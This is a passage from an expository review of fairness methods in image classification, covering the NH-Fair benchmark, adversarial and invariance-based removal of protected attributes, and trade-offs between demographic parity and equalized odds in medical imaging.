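Some researchers already treat corrections for spurious correlations as fairness methods. For example, *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) lists JTT and GroupDRO among five "established fairness methods". To find out whether such methods make classifiers fairer, researchers have to measure the gaps between protected groups directly, on several datasets, and compare the results with those of an equally tuned baseline.

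Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared standard training with 13 methods on a benchmark called NH-Fair ("NH" stands for "no harm"). GroupDRO, DFR and resampling come from work on spurious correlations and class imbalance. Others, such as GapReg and FSCL, were designed for fairness. GapReg adds a penalty to the loss for the gap between groups, and FSCL trains the network to extract similar features from people with the same label, whichever group they belong to. Two methods only alter the training images. Mixup blends pairs of images, and RandAugment applies random changes such as rotations and shifts.

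All methods started from the same small pretrained network. On each dataset, for each method and for standard training, the researchers tried 100 to 200 combinations of settings, including the optimizer (the rule that updates the network's parameters), and then averaged the results of five runs. The comparison took more than 10,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

Such tuning matters because ordinary settings can change fairness scores as much as a debiasing method does. On Waterbirds, halving the number of images per training step from 256 to 128 raised the equalized-odds score of standard training from 66.5 to 75.7, where 100 means equal rates. Using a larger network raised it to 80.6. A new method can therefore look effective only because its inventors tuned it and not the baseline. The main comparison used the 66.5 baseline, although standard training could score higher.

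#### The no-harm criterion

Tan and colleagues wanted methods that make a classifier fairer without making it worse for anyone. Let $R_a(f)$ be the average error of classifier $f$ in protected group $a$. A debiased classifier meets the no-harm criterion if

$$R_a(f) \le R_a(f_{\text{ERM}}) \quad \text{for every group } a$$

where $f_{\text{ERM}}$ is the classifier from standard training. There are many possible versions of that classifier, one for each combination of settings. The researchers noted the best accuracy that any of them reached for each group, and chose the version that came closest to reaching both at once.

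They then sorted the debiased classifiers into four zones. In the "optimal" zone, both groups do better than under standard training, and in the "degradation" zone, both do worse. In the "sub-optimal" zone, the worse-served group gains and the better-served group loses. The reverse happens in the "unwanted" zone. For each method, the researchers picked a classifier from the best zone it reached on validation images and checked where that classifier fell on test images. The groups here are all women and all men, not the four cells, so the invented blond-hair classifier would be in the degradation zone.

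The table shows how many of the seven datasets fell in each zone on the test images, for some of the methods and for all of them together. (OxonFair, which adjusts a classifier's outputs, ran on only six.)

| Method | Optimal | Sub-optimal | Degradation | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixup | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| DFR | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
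| GroupDRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| GapReg | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| All 13 methods | 29 | 9 | 39 | 13 |

The most common result was worse performance for both groups. GroupDRO beat standard training for both groups on only one dataset, Fitz17k, a collection of skin photographs. DFR was in the optimal zone on the validation images for all seven datasets, but on only two test sets. This may be because DFR normally retrains the last layer on held-out images, which inflates its validation scores.

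Many of these gains and losses are small, and the zones do not account for chance. For example, RandAugment raised average accuracy on CelebA from 86.57% to 86.72%, but individual runs typically varied by about 0.2 points. The table is stronger evidence that the specialised methods have no reliable advantage than that any one of them does harm.

#### Equalized odds on birds and on people

The zones have another weakness, which is easiest to see on Waterbirds. With standard training, the classifier's overall accuracy differed by only 2.9 points between land and water backgrounds, but its accuracy on birds of the same type differed by 33.5 points on average. It tended to miss waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so these differences largely cancelled out in the overall accuracy for each background. A method can therefore remove almost all of this reliance on the background without bringing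 the two overall accuracies much closer together.

Equalized odds does reflect the improvement, because it compares the two groups on images with the same true label. NH-Fair measures it by averaging the accuracy gap between the groups across classes and subtracting the result from 100.

| Dataset | Label; attribute | Standard training | GroupDRO | DFR | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird; background | 66.5 | 67.3 | 97.8 | 69.0 |
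| CelebA | Wavy hair; sex | 81.9 | 78.7 | 81.8 | 81.7 |
| UTKFace | Sex; white or non-white | 97.6 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 |
| FairFace | Race, in seven classes; sex | 96.2 | 96.3 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Facet | Whether the face is visible; sex | 96.5 | 93.8 | 96.8 | 96.7 |
| HAM10000 | Malignant skin lesion; age | 88.2 | 90.9 | 91.3 | 88.4 |
| Fitz17k | Malignant skin condition; skin tone | 94.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 95.6 |

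DFR nearly eliminated the gap between backgrounds on Waterbirds but left the gap between men and women on CelebA unchanged. The CelebA task was to recognise wavy hair, not the usual blond hair, so this result does not contradict DFR's high worst-group accuracy on the standard CelebA benchmark. But it shows that success on Waterbirds is a poor guide to how the same method will affect a protected group.

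GroupDRO's low score on Waterbirds is surprising, since earlier studies found large gains in the worst cell. The selection procedure may be responsible, because it compared total accuracy on each background and so did not favor classifiers that did well in the rare cells.

In the published averages, ten of the 13 methods improved both accuracy (or AUC, for the two skin datasets) and equalized odds on Waterbirds, compared with six on Fitz17k, five on Facet, two on HAM10000, and none on CelebA, UTKFace or FairFace. Tan and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations may be easier to correct than gaps between protected groups, and that researchers who test fairness methods on Waterbirds may overestimate how well they work.

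A simpler explanation for UTKFace and FairFace is that standard training already scored above 96, which left little room to improve. CelebA is more informative because standard training was 18 points short of equality there. GapReg raised the score to 93.9 but lowered average accuracy by about one point. MCDP, which also penalises differences between groups, reached 89.6 and lowered accuracy by six points. So a method that targets the gap directly can shrink it, but the classifier then gets some people wrong whom it previously classified correctly.

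NH-Fair does not identify why the CelebA gap exists. Tan and colleagues note that each dataset may combine several problems, such as poor image quality, class imbalance and spurious correlations, which they did not try to separate. If the gap comes mainly from something other than a shortcut, we should not expect methods that remove shortcuts to close it. Bell and colleagues suspected the same of the regional gap on Dollar Street.

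A high equalized-odds score also doesn't show that a classifier works well, since one that called every lesion benign would score 100 and miss every cancer. On HAM10000, MCDP scored 99.5 on equalized odds, but its AUC was 83.0, compared with 88.4 for standard training.

#### What random augmentation achieved

RandAugment's record of seven out of seven is the most practical result in NH-Fair. The method was not designed for fairness, needs no labels for sex, race or age, and adds almost no training time. Tan and colleagues left out colour changes because skin tone was one of the attributes under study. They recommend trying augmentation before any specialised fairness method.

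They also write that RandAugment "consistently delivers parity gains", but in their own results the accuracy gap between groups was wider with RandAugment than with standard training on five of the seven datasets. On FairFace, for instance, overall accuracy rose from 66.8% to 68.4%. Accuracy improved for both men and women, but it improved more for the group that already had the higher accuracy, so the gap grew from 0.9 to 1.4 points. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether fairness requires equal performance or the best possible performance for everyone.

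Combining the two kinds of method gave mixed results. On UTKFace, combining RandAugment with GroupDRO reduced the accuracy gap from 2.3 to 1.6 points and slightly raised accuracy. On HAM10000, it lowered the AUC and did not improve equalized odds.

### Models trained on images and text

Large models trained on huge collections of images and text might have smaller gaps, because their training data includes many more kinds of people. Tan and colleagues tested this without further training. They gave CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, two captions to choose between. They also put questions such as "Is the person in the photo wavy-haired?" to several vision-language models that answer in words. These were versions of LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and Llama with 4 to 109 billion parameters, all released by 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

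The largest models of each family recognised sex with 97% accuracy on UTKFace, against 93% for the small network with standard training. On CelebA they did worse than the small network. Llama 4 Scout came closest, with 83.7% accuracy and a 7.6-point gap between men and women, compared with 86.6% and 6.8 points for the small network. Gemma 3 had a smaller gap of 4.5 points, but it was less accurate for both sexes.

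LLaVA's result on CelebA shows how much the measures can differ. Its largest version had an equalized-odds score of 97.4, well above the 81.9 of standard training, but it answered only 45% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy for men and women differed by 21 points. Among people with the same kind of hair, the model made errors at almost the same rate for men and women. But wavy hair is not equally common in the two sexes, so errors concentrated in one hair class produce a large difference in overall accuracy.

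Larger models did not reliably have smaller accuracy gaps. From the smallest to the largest version, the gap averaged over five datasets fell from 10.5 to 3.2 points for Gemma 3 but rose from 3.9 to 7.3 points for LLaVA.

The gap also depended on how the question was worded. With the original question, a mid-sized Gemma 3 model had a gap of 1.8 points on CelebA. When the researchers told it to classify hair texture as wavy or non-wavy, accuracy rose from 66% to 75%, and the gap grew to 23.6 points. Tan and colleagues describe the models as broadly consistent across wordings, with a few extreme exceptions, but an auditor who used only one wording could have reported either figure.

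Two debiasing methods for CLIP also had uneven effects. SFID, which replaces features that seem to depend on a spurious correlation, raised CLIP's equalized-odds score from 83.7 to 95.7 on CelebA and from 74.0 to 95.6 on Waterbirds, and lowered accuracy by about two points on each. On Fitz17k, it lowered the equalized-odds score from 89.9 to 85.9. FairerCLIP hardly changed the score on CelebA or Waterbirds.

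### Earlier comparisons

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found, as NH-Fair later did, that a method's success depends on the dataset. Their study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models*, compared 13 methods on three image datasets, using five measures of fairness and two of accuracy. No method was best in every comparison. Results varied so much between datasets and protected attributes that the researchers suspect many methods are overfitted to the datasets used to develop them.

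In the 2024 study, methods that change the training data worked best, methods that change the training procedure came next, and methods that adjust a finished model did worst. The data methods were undersampling, oversampling, reweighting and a related sampling method called Bias Mimicking. These closely resemble the simplest corrections for spurious correlations, so the result gives some support to the idea that such corrections also improve fairness. In NH-Fair, however, resampling benefited both groups on only two of the seven datasets, and Bias Mimicking did so on only three.

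The study is less clear on whether the choice of fairness measure affects the ranking. According to its abstract, different measures give "significantly different assessment results", but according to its list of main findings, the methods are largely insensitive to the measure and a few measures could represent the rest.

Older work outside image classification was no more encouraging. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) tested 17 methods on eight tasks. The methods improved fairness in 46% of the cases examined and reduced both fairness and performance in 25%. Even when a gap shrinks, it may be because some people now get worse results, as in the vision studies that *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites.

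### Whether each kind of method achieves the other's aim

Benchmark comparisons measure outcomes, so they do not show whether a fairer classifier has stopped using the feature that caused the problem. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) examined whether fairness methods reduce a network's reliance on an unwanted feature, and whether methods for removing unwanted features make the network fairer.

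In one study, researchers trained a network to recognise smiling in CelebA photographs. They discarded some of the images so that smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie in one experiment and a hat in another. The test images had no such correlation. The necktie and the hat stood in for protected attributes, and equalized odds compared people who wore them with people who did not.

To see which parts of a picture the network relied on, the researchers used saliency maps, which assign each pixel a number for its contribution to the prediction. They drew a rectangle $R$ around the area where the necktie usually is, and calculated the share of the total relevance that fell inside it:

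$$\frac{\sum_{k \in R} s_k}{\sum_{k} s_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is the relevance of pixel $k$, and the lower sum covers the whole image. Three other measures were how much the relevance inside the rectangle fell after debiasing, how many pixels it fell in, and whether the fall was statistically significant.

The two feature-removal methods, both versions of ClArC, targeted the necktie. Neither has a fairness objective, but both moved relevance away from the necktie, narrowed the equalized-odds gap and lowered accuracy. Two fairness methods based on adversarial training, in which a second network tries to detect the attribute, had similar effects. The one that optimised equalized odds directly had the smallest gap and also shifted much of the relevance out of the rectangle.

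Sztukiewicz and colleagues infer that the relationship runs in both directions, but their fifth method is an exception. It changes only the thresholds at which scores become predictions, which can equalise error rates without changing the network, and it left the saliency maps unchanged. A classifier can therefore satisfy a fairness measure and still rely on the necktie as much as before. If neckties later become less common among the people being classified, thresholds chosen for the old correlation may no longer be right.

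The evidence in the other direction is also narrower than it may seem. Unlike a necktie, which fits in a rectangle, the signs of a person's sex or age are spread over the whole face. The researchers point out that neckties are a proxy for being male in CelebA, but they did not compare error rates for men and women. A network that ignores neckties could still use beards. The experiment supports the claim that removing a feature narrows the gap between people who have it and people who do not, at least when the experimenters created the correlation and know where the feature is.

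### The argument that the problems are equivalent

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, argues for a much stronger connection, in which spurious correlations, unfairness and class imbalance are forms of the same problem, so a method that solves one should also work on the others. If that is right, research on Waterbirds is fairness research, regardless of the attribute involved.

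The argument starts from a single definition of bias:

$$\mathcal{B} = I(\hat{Y}; A \mid Y)$$

Conditional mutual information measures how much the attribute $A$ reveals about the prediction $\hat{Y}$ once the true label $Y$ is known. It is zero exactly when people with the same true label have the same chance of each prediction in both groups, which is equalized odds. The definition is the same whether $A$ is a background or a person's sex. This part of the argument is correct, and it explains why a correction aimed at sex in CelebA can reduce gaps between men and women.

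Mehta then presents a theorem about two problems with different attributes. If a classifier has nearly the same $\mathcal{B}$ in both, and their images overlap enough, its worst-group accuracy should also be nearly the same. If $\mathcal{B}$ differs by at most $\epsilon$ and the overlap is $\eta$, the difference in worst-group accuracy should be at most of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}/\eta$.

A simple counterexample shows that the theorem does not hold in general. Suppose a classifier is always right on one dataset. Half of a second dataset consists of similar images, and the other half consists of images the classifier gets wrong, with the errors spread evenly over both groups. The overlap is one half, and $\mathcal{B}$ is zero on both datasets because the errors do not depend on the attribute. The theorem then requires equal worst-group accuracy, but the accuracy is 100% on the first dataset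 and 50% on the second. $\mathcal{B}$ does not reflect this difference because it measures how unevenly errors are distributed, not how many there are.

The paper also gives a formula for converting a spurious correlation into an equivalent imbalance between cells. If $\alpha$ is the difference between the two classes in how often the attribute occurs, and both classes are equally common, the equivalent ratio is

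$$r \approx \frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear on water, so $\alpha$ is 0.9 and the formula gives a ratio of 19 to 1.

For evidence, Mehta compares pairs of datasets and reports that the predicted and observed differences in worst-group accuracy agree to within one percentage point in all six pairs. Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Mehta gives the difference between CelebA and Adult, a set of census records used to predict income, as 3.7 points. But in the paper's results table, worst-group accuracy under standard training is 47.2% on CelebA and 71.2% on Adult, a difference of 24 points. With DFR the difference is 3.8 points. Another pair matches coloured digits with $\alpha = 0.95$ to a dataset with a 10-to-1 imbalance, but the formula gives 39 to 1.

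Mehta reports that, in the transfer experiments, a model trained with GroupDRO on CelebA had a worst-group accuracy of 77.8% on Adult, almost as high as the 79.1% reached by training on Adult. Mehta does not explain how a network trained on photographs of faces can process census records. The theorem requires both problems to have the same kind of input, which these do not.

The paper lists demographic parity and equalized odds among its measures, but its tables report only accuracy and $\mathcal{B}$. As the blond-hair example shows, two corrections with the same worst-group accuracy can leave very different gaps. NH-Fair did measure the gaps, and it found that DFR gained 31 points on Waterbirds but nothing on CelebA. A defender of equivalence could attribute this difference to a weaker correlation between wavy hair and sex than between birds and backgrounds, which would mean the two problems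 were never equivalent. In that case, a developer cannot assume that a method will transfer and has to measure the gaps on the data in question.

Mehta also accepts that the equivalence fails when the supposedly spurious feature is a cause of the label. It therefore doesn't hold for many medical problems, since age and sex affect the risk of many diseases.

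## What happens when information about race, sex or age is removed from a model

Several debiasing methods try to remove a protected attribute, such as sex, from a classifier's internal representation, the list of numbers that its earlier layers compute from an image and pass to the last layer, so that the classifier cannot use the attribute to discriminate. Attributes are hard to remove, and when a disease is more common in one group than in another, complete removal forces the classifier to make errors.

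### Training against an adversary

Adversarial removal uses two networks. The first, the predictor, turns an image into a representation $Z$ and then into a prediction. The second, the adversary, receives $Z$ and learns to predict an attribute such as the person's sex. Training alternates between the two. The adversary's parameters change to reduce its loss $L_A$, and then the predictor's parameters change to reduce its own loss $L_P$ while increasing the adversary's:

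$$\min_{\text{predictor}} \; L_P - \lambda L_A$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to hide the attribute. If training succeeds, the adversary can do no better than guess. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) used this method to remove gender from image representations. In one version, a network altered the images themselves, so the researchers could see what kind of information it removed.

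A change that improves the prediction can also make the attribute easier to detect. To prevent this, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, use two gradients, $g_P$ and $g_A$. These are the directions in which changing the predictor's parameters raises $L_P$ and $L_A$ fastest. Each training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction to

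$$g_P - \frac{g_P \cdot g_A}{\lVert g_A \rVert^2}\, g_A - \alpha\, g_A$$

The first term improves the prediction. The second cancels the part of that improvement that would affect the adversary, and the third makes the adversary worse, with strength $\alpha$.

In Zhang and colleagues' method, the adversary receives the predictor's output instead of its representation. With the output alone, the method aims at demographic parity. If the adversary also receives the true label, the method aims at equalized odds, because the output then must not add information about the attribute beyond what the label gives. Zhang and colleagues prove that the predictor meets these goals if the adversary is optimal and the output still does not help it predict the attribute. Their proof that training reaches this point needs further assumptions, which they admit rarely hold for neural networks.

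In a small simulation in the same paper, an attribute $r$, which is 0 or 1, tends to raise both a measurement $u$ and the chance of a positive label. An ordinary model scored people by roughly $0.7u + 0.7r$. The model trained against an adversary used $0.6u - 0.6r + 0.6$. It still used the attribute, but subtracted it to cancel its effect on the measurement. Two people with the same measurement therefore got different scores if they belonged to different groups, even though nobody could infer the group from the score.

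In distribution matching, the developer adds a penalty to the loss for the distance between the distributions of men's and women's representations. The developer picks a formula to measure this distance, so the method needs no adversary. A common choice is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the two groups' averages on many functions of the features.

### Checking that the attribute is gone

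An attribute may remain in a model's representation even when the adversary trained to detect it can only guess. To check, researchers train a new classifier, called a probe, on the finished representation. In experiments on text, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) reports that the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, but a new network with the same design and training data reached 56.0%. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also found that a simple probe could recover considerable information about the attributes after adversarial training.

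Wang and colleagues tried adversarial removal on their set of colour and grey photographs. A probe's accuracy at telling colour from grey fell from 99.0% to 78.2%, which means much of the information remained. The classifier's accuracy at recognising the objects fell from 88.5% to about 84%. On CelebA, removing gender information lowered the average precision for 34 facial attributes from 74.7% to 71.9%.

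In one experiment, a network was trained only on colour images, so that colour could not be associated with any class. A probe of its representation still classified new images as colour or grey with 82% accuracy, so a network can encode an attribute that was of no use in training.

### Two kinds of invariance

A representation is invariant to an attribute if it has the same distribution in both groups. This can hold across whole groups or only among people with the same true label.

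Whole-group invariance, technically called marginal invariance, requires

$$P(Z \mid A=0) = P(Z \mid A=1)$$

The prediction $\hat{Y}$ depends only on $Z$, so if $Z$ has the same distribution for men and women, $\hat{Y}$ does too. The classifier then flags the same share of each group, which is called demographic parity.

Within-label invariance, or class-conditional invariance, makes the same comparison separately for sick and healthy people:

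$$P(Z \mid Y=y, A=0) = P(Z \mid Y=y, A=1) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

By the same reasoning, the classifier satisfies equalized odds, meaning that it flags the same share of sick men as sick women, and the same share of healthy men as healthy women.

To see how the two are related, let $\pi_a$ be the prevalence in group $a$, the share of its members who have the disease. If $S_a$ and $H_a$ are the distributions of $Z$ among its sick and its healthy members, the distribution for the whole group is a mixture of the two:

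$$\pi_a S_a + (1-\pi_a) H_a$$

Suppose a model's representations of sick people have the same distribution in both groups, and so do its representations of healthy people. If the disease is more common in one group, the overall distributions will still differ between the groups, unless the representation does not distinguish sick people from healthy people, which would make it useless for diagnosis.

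### The cost of demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated the minimum number of errors that demographic parity causes. Let $e_a$ be the error rate in group $a$ and $r_a$ the share of the group that the classifier flags. If 30% of a group are sick and the classifier flags 20%, it must be wrong about at least 10%. In general, $|\pi_a - r_a| \le e_a$. Demographic parity makes $r_0$ and $r_1$ equal to the same value $r$, so

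$$|\pi_0 - \pi_1| \le |\pi_0 - r| + |r - \pi_1| \le e_0 + e_1$$

The two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence between them, so at least one group must have an error rate of at least half that difference. The proof holds for any classifier, so a better network or training method cannot avoid this. By contrast, *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that equal error rates in the two groups are compatible with perfect predictions.

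Suppose that two groups have 1,000 members each, and that 30% of the first and 10% of the second are sick. A hospital's classifier ranks every sick person above every healthy one, but demographic parity requires the hospital to flag the same share of both groups, and it chooses 20%. In the first group, the classifier flags 200 of the 300 sick people and misses a third of them. In the second, it flags all 100 sick people and, to reach 20%, also flags 100 of the 900 healthy people, or 11%. The error rate is 10% in each group, and the two rates add up to 20%, the minimum possible under demographic parity.

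The hospital can shift errors from one group to the other but cannot avoid them. If it flags 10% of each group, it makes no errors in the second group but misses 200 cases in the first.

Suppose a less accurate classifier satisfies equalized odds instead. In both groups, it detects 80% of sick people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. The table compares the two classifiers.

| | Demographic parity, first group | Demographic parity, second group | Equalized odds, first group | Equalized odds, second group |
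|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick people flagged | 200 of 300 | 100 of 100 | 240 of 300 | 80 of 100 |
| Healthy people flagged | 0 of 700 | 100 of 900 | 70 of 700 | 90 of 900 |
| Share of group flagged | 20% | 20% | 31% | 17% |
| Positive results that are right | 100% | 50% | 77% | 47% |

With equalized odds, a positive result is right 77% of the time in the first group and 47% in the second. A doctor who treats everyone with a positive result will treat more healthy than sick people in the second group. The odds that a positive result is right are

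$$\frac{\pi_a}{1-\pi_a} \times \frac{\text{true-positive rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

Equalized odds makes the second fraction the same for both groups, so the result differs whenever the prevalence does. Zhao and Gordon cite a general proof that when prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect yes-or-no classifier cannot satisfy equalized odds and also give positive and negative results the same meaning in each group. A similar proof shows that if risk scores are calibrated in both groups, their distributions cannot match between the groups' sick people and also between their healthy people. Calibrated scores can still give equal error rates at one chosen threshold.

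Equalized odds has an advantage if prevalence changes. Suppose the disease becomes twice as common in the second group, but sick and healthy people look the same as before. The second classifier still detects 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. The first classifier, with its threshold unchanged, now flags 29% of the second group and 20% of the first group, so demographic parity no longer holds.

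But within-label invariance can hide real medical differences. If doctors diagnose women later, the sick women in a dataset will tend to be more severely ill than the sick men. Matching their representations would then make the same representation stand for a more serious condition in a woman than in a man.

### Experiments on tabular data

In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (2026), Parikh, Petersen and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. For the main comparison, they removed half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer, in both the training and test data. In the Dutch census data, for example, 20% of the remaining women and 62% of the men had high-level occupations.

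The experiments used Fair Normalizing Flows to enforce invariance. This distribution-matching method estimates each group's probability density and makes the two densities overlap. Several kinds of probe then tested whether the attribute could still be recovered. Each table cell lists the results for standard training, whole-group invariance and within-label invariance, in that order. Gaps are in percentage points, and the last column compares how often a positive prediction is correct in each group.

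| Dataset (label; attribute) | AUC on the task | AUC of best probe | Demographic-parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Gap in correct positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (high income; sex) | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.93 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 40 / 4 / 17 | 28 / 40 / 8 | 18 / 49 / 40 |
| Dutch census (occupation; sex) | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.77 / 0.52 / 0.68 | 30 / 1 / 27 | 5 / 31 / 3 | 27 / 63 / 34 |
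| Communities and Crime (violent crime; racial composition) | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.55 / 0.74 | 43 / 5 / 40 | 20 / 28 / 28 | 50 / 71 / 53 |
| Taiwan credit (default; sex) | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.52 / 0.54 | 7 / 1 / 4 | 8 / 14 / 1 | 19 / 28 / 18 |
| COMPAS (reoffending; race) | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.56 / 0.56 | 21 / 2 / 10 | 15 / 11 / 4 | 23 / 33 / 27 |

Whole-group invariance nearly achieved demographic parity on all five datasets, but it lowered AUC by 0.07 to 0.19 and made positive predictions less comparable between groups on every dataset. It also widened the equalized-odds gap on four of them. Within-label invariance narrowed that gap on four datasets and lowered AUC by at most 0.03. It did not narrow the gap on Communities and Crime, which has only 400 test examples and gave results that varied a lot between runs.

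Whether the equalized-odds gap grows depends on the classification threshold. The table uses the threshold that best separates positive from negative examples on validation data. With the usual threshold of 0.5, whole-group invariance widened the gap only on the Dutch census. On Adult, it shrank the gap from 39 points to 6, because the model predicted a high income for very few people of either sex. This is consistent with the theory, which rules out a gap of zero under exact whole-group invariance but allows a smaller gap than under standard training.

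### Experiments on chest X-rays

The X-ray results look quite different. The tasks were to detect edema and an enlarged heart in images from CheXpert. After Parikh and colleagues deleted half of the women's positive images, 31% of the men's test images and 21% of the women's showed edema. The figures for an enlarged heart were 16% and 9%.

| Task | Training | AUC on the task | AUC of best probe for sex | Demographic-parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Gap in correct positives |
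|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | Standard | 0.84 | 0.98 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Edema | Whole-group invariance | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Edema | Within-label invariance | 0.83 | 0.60 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Enlarged heart | Standard | 0.85 | 0.98 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Enlarged heart | Whole-group invariance | 0.84 | 0.64 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Enlarged heart | Within-label invariance | 0.84 | 0.62 | 4 | 1 | 15 |

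Both kinds of invariance removed most of the information about sex and barely lowered the AUC. Both also narrowed the equalized-odds gap, although whole-group invariance had widened it on most of the tabular data.

The edema figures may explain why. Under within-label invariance, error rates were almost equal, but the classifier still flagged men 5 points more often than women because a larger share of the men had edema. Under standard training the difference was 15 points, so that classifier must have flagged men more readily than women with the same true label. Whole-group invariance at a medium setting roughly cancelled this excess and left an equalized-odds gap of 2 points. At the strongest setting the gap rose to 5 points, probably because the classifier now flagged women more readily.

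The reason the AUC fell so little is less clear. The difference in prevalence was smaller than in most of the tabular datasets, but it was almost as small in the Taiwan credit data, where the AUC fell by 0.07. An X-ray also contains far more detail than the four to seven fields per person or community in the tabular data, which may make it easier to discard information about sex and keep the signs of disease.

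Calibration got worse in both tasks. With standard training, women's average edema score matched the share of women who had edema. Under whole-group invariance, the average score was 7 points too high for women and 3 points too low for men. Under within-label invariance, it was 5 points too high for women and 2 points too low for men.

Adversarial training removed much less information about sex, which probes still recovered with an AUC of about 0.95, but the equalized-odds gap was only 3 points for edema and 4 for an enlarged heart. Parikh and colleagues suspect that in many of the earlier studies that reported benefits from removal, the methods likewise improved the network by restricting it somewhat, without removing the information they targeted.

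A smaller trial on edema covered 51 configurations of many methods, with one training run each. After one method erased only the linear traces of sex, a probe could still predict it with an AUC of 0.96. The strictest setting of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) brought the probe close to chance, but MMD lowered the AUC for edema from 0.84 to between 0.80 and 0.82.

These experiments are a limited test of the theory, because none of the X-ray representations in the main comparison reached exact invariance and the researchers had created much of the difference in prevalence themselves. They are better evidence of what developers can expect from existing methods. Parikh and colleagues recommend encoding as little of an attribute as accurate and fair predictions allow, instead of trying to eliminate it. They also see no reason to prefer whole-group to within-label invariance, but that assumes the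 labels are right. If doctors have systematically missed a disease in one group, equalized odds measured against their diagnoses preserves the mistake.

### When removal can be effective and harmless

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, asked when removal can give patients better diagnoses and not just more equal ones. They divide the features of an image into those that the disease causes, $X_Z$, and those that the attribute causes, $X_A$. In a photograph of a skin lesion, $X_Z$ is the lesion and $X_A$ may be the colour of the surrounding skin. They call data unbiased if the attribute features add nothing to what the disease features already reveal about the label:

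$$P(Y \mid X_Z, X_A) = P(Y \mid X_Z)$$

Removal is effective if it deletes information about the attribute that standard training would have encoded. It is harmless if the remaining representation is as informative about the label as the whole image. Jones and colleagues argue that removal cannot be both if the test data have the same distribution as the training data:

1. A well-trained network encodes only features that help it predict the label. It encodes the attribute only if the training data are biased, so removal can be effective only on biased training data.
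2. A representation without the attribute can draw only on the disease features. It loses nothing only if the attribute features are useless on the test data, so removal can be harmless only on unbiased test data.
3. If both sets of data have the same distribution, they cannot be biased and unbiased at once.

Removing information about race, sex or age can therefore work without doing harm only if the training data link that attribute to the label in a way that will be absent when the model is used. Most comparisons split one dataset at random into training and test images, which would explain why they rarely find that removal helps.

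Both premises have exceptions. The first does not account for information that a network encodes incidentally, as Wang and colleagues' network did despite being trained only on colour images. As an exception to the second, Jones and colleagues accept that removing information might help a network with too little data by keeping it from learning irrelevant features.

The second also fails in some cases. Suppose a disease is equally common in women and men but makes a spot bright in women and dark in men. A network could use the patient's sex to interpret the spot and then encode only whether the disease is present. This representation does not reveal sex and loses no information about the disease, even though the data are biased by the definition above. So the proof does not cover every kind of bias. But when prevalence differs between groups, the minimum error under demographic parity still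 applies, however the network uses the attribute.

#### Three kinds of bias

To test the argument, Jones and colleagues trained 660 networks on 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, using chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. They biased the training data by taking half of the positive cases in one group and either deleting them, blurring their images or labelling them as healthy. They left the test data unchanged.

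When the training data were also unaltered, adversarial removal gave no clear improvement for either group in any of the 11 combinations. With biased training data, it helped the affected group only when the bias was blurring and the attribute was easy to recognise from the images. Within-label removal showed the same pattern. The researchers added these biases to datasets they treated as unbiased, and real biases may be less clear-cut.

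Networks can recognise an attribute much more easily in some types of image than in others. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) reports that networks trained to recognise sex did so with an AUC of 0.64 from retinal photographs and 0.98 or more from chest X-rays. Networks trained to recognise race from chest X-rays had an AUC of about 0.94. Where the attribute was hard to recognise, removing information about it substantially lowered accuracy for both groups, probably because the few features that reveal the attribute are also needed for the diagnosis.

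The primer also describes an experiment that shows how encoding an attribute can do harm. Jones and Glocker report that when a quarter of one group's positive cases were mislabelled "healthy", standard training did not lose significant accuracy on datasets where the AUC for predicting the attribute was below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled group tended to fall more the easier the group was to recognise. A network that can recognise the group can learn a separate rule for it, including the mistakes in its labels. Removing information about the attribute did little to reduce the harm from mislabelling in the 660-network experiment, although one would expect it to prevent the network from learning such a rule.

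### When the attribute is a real cause of disease

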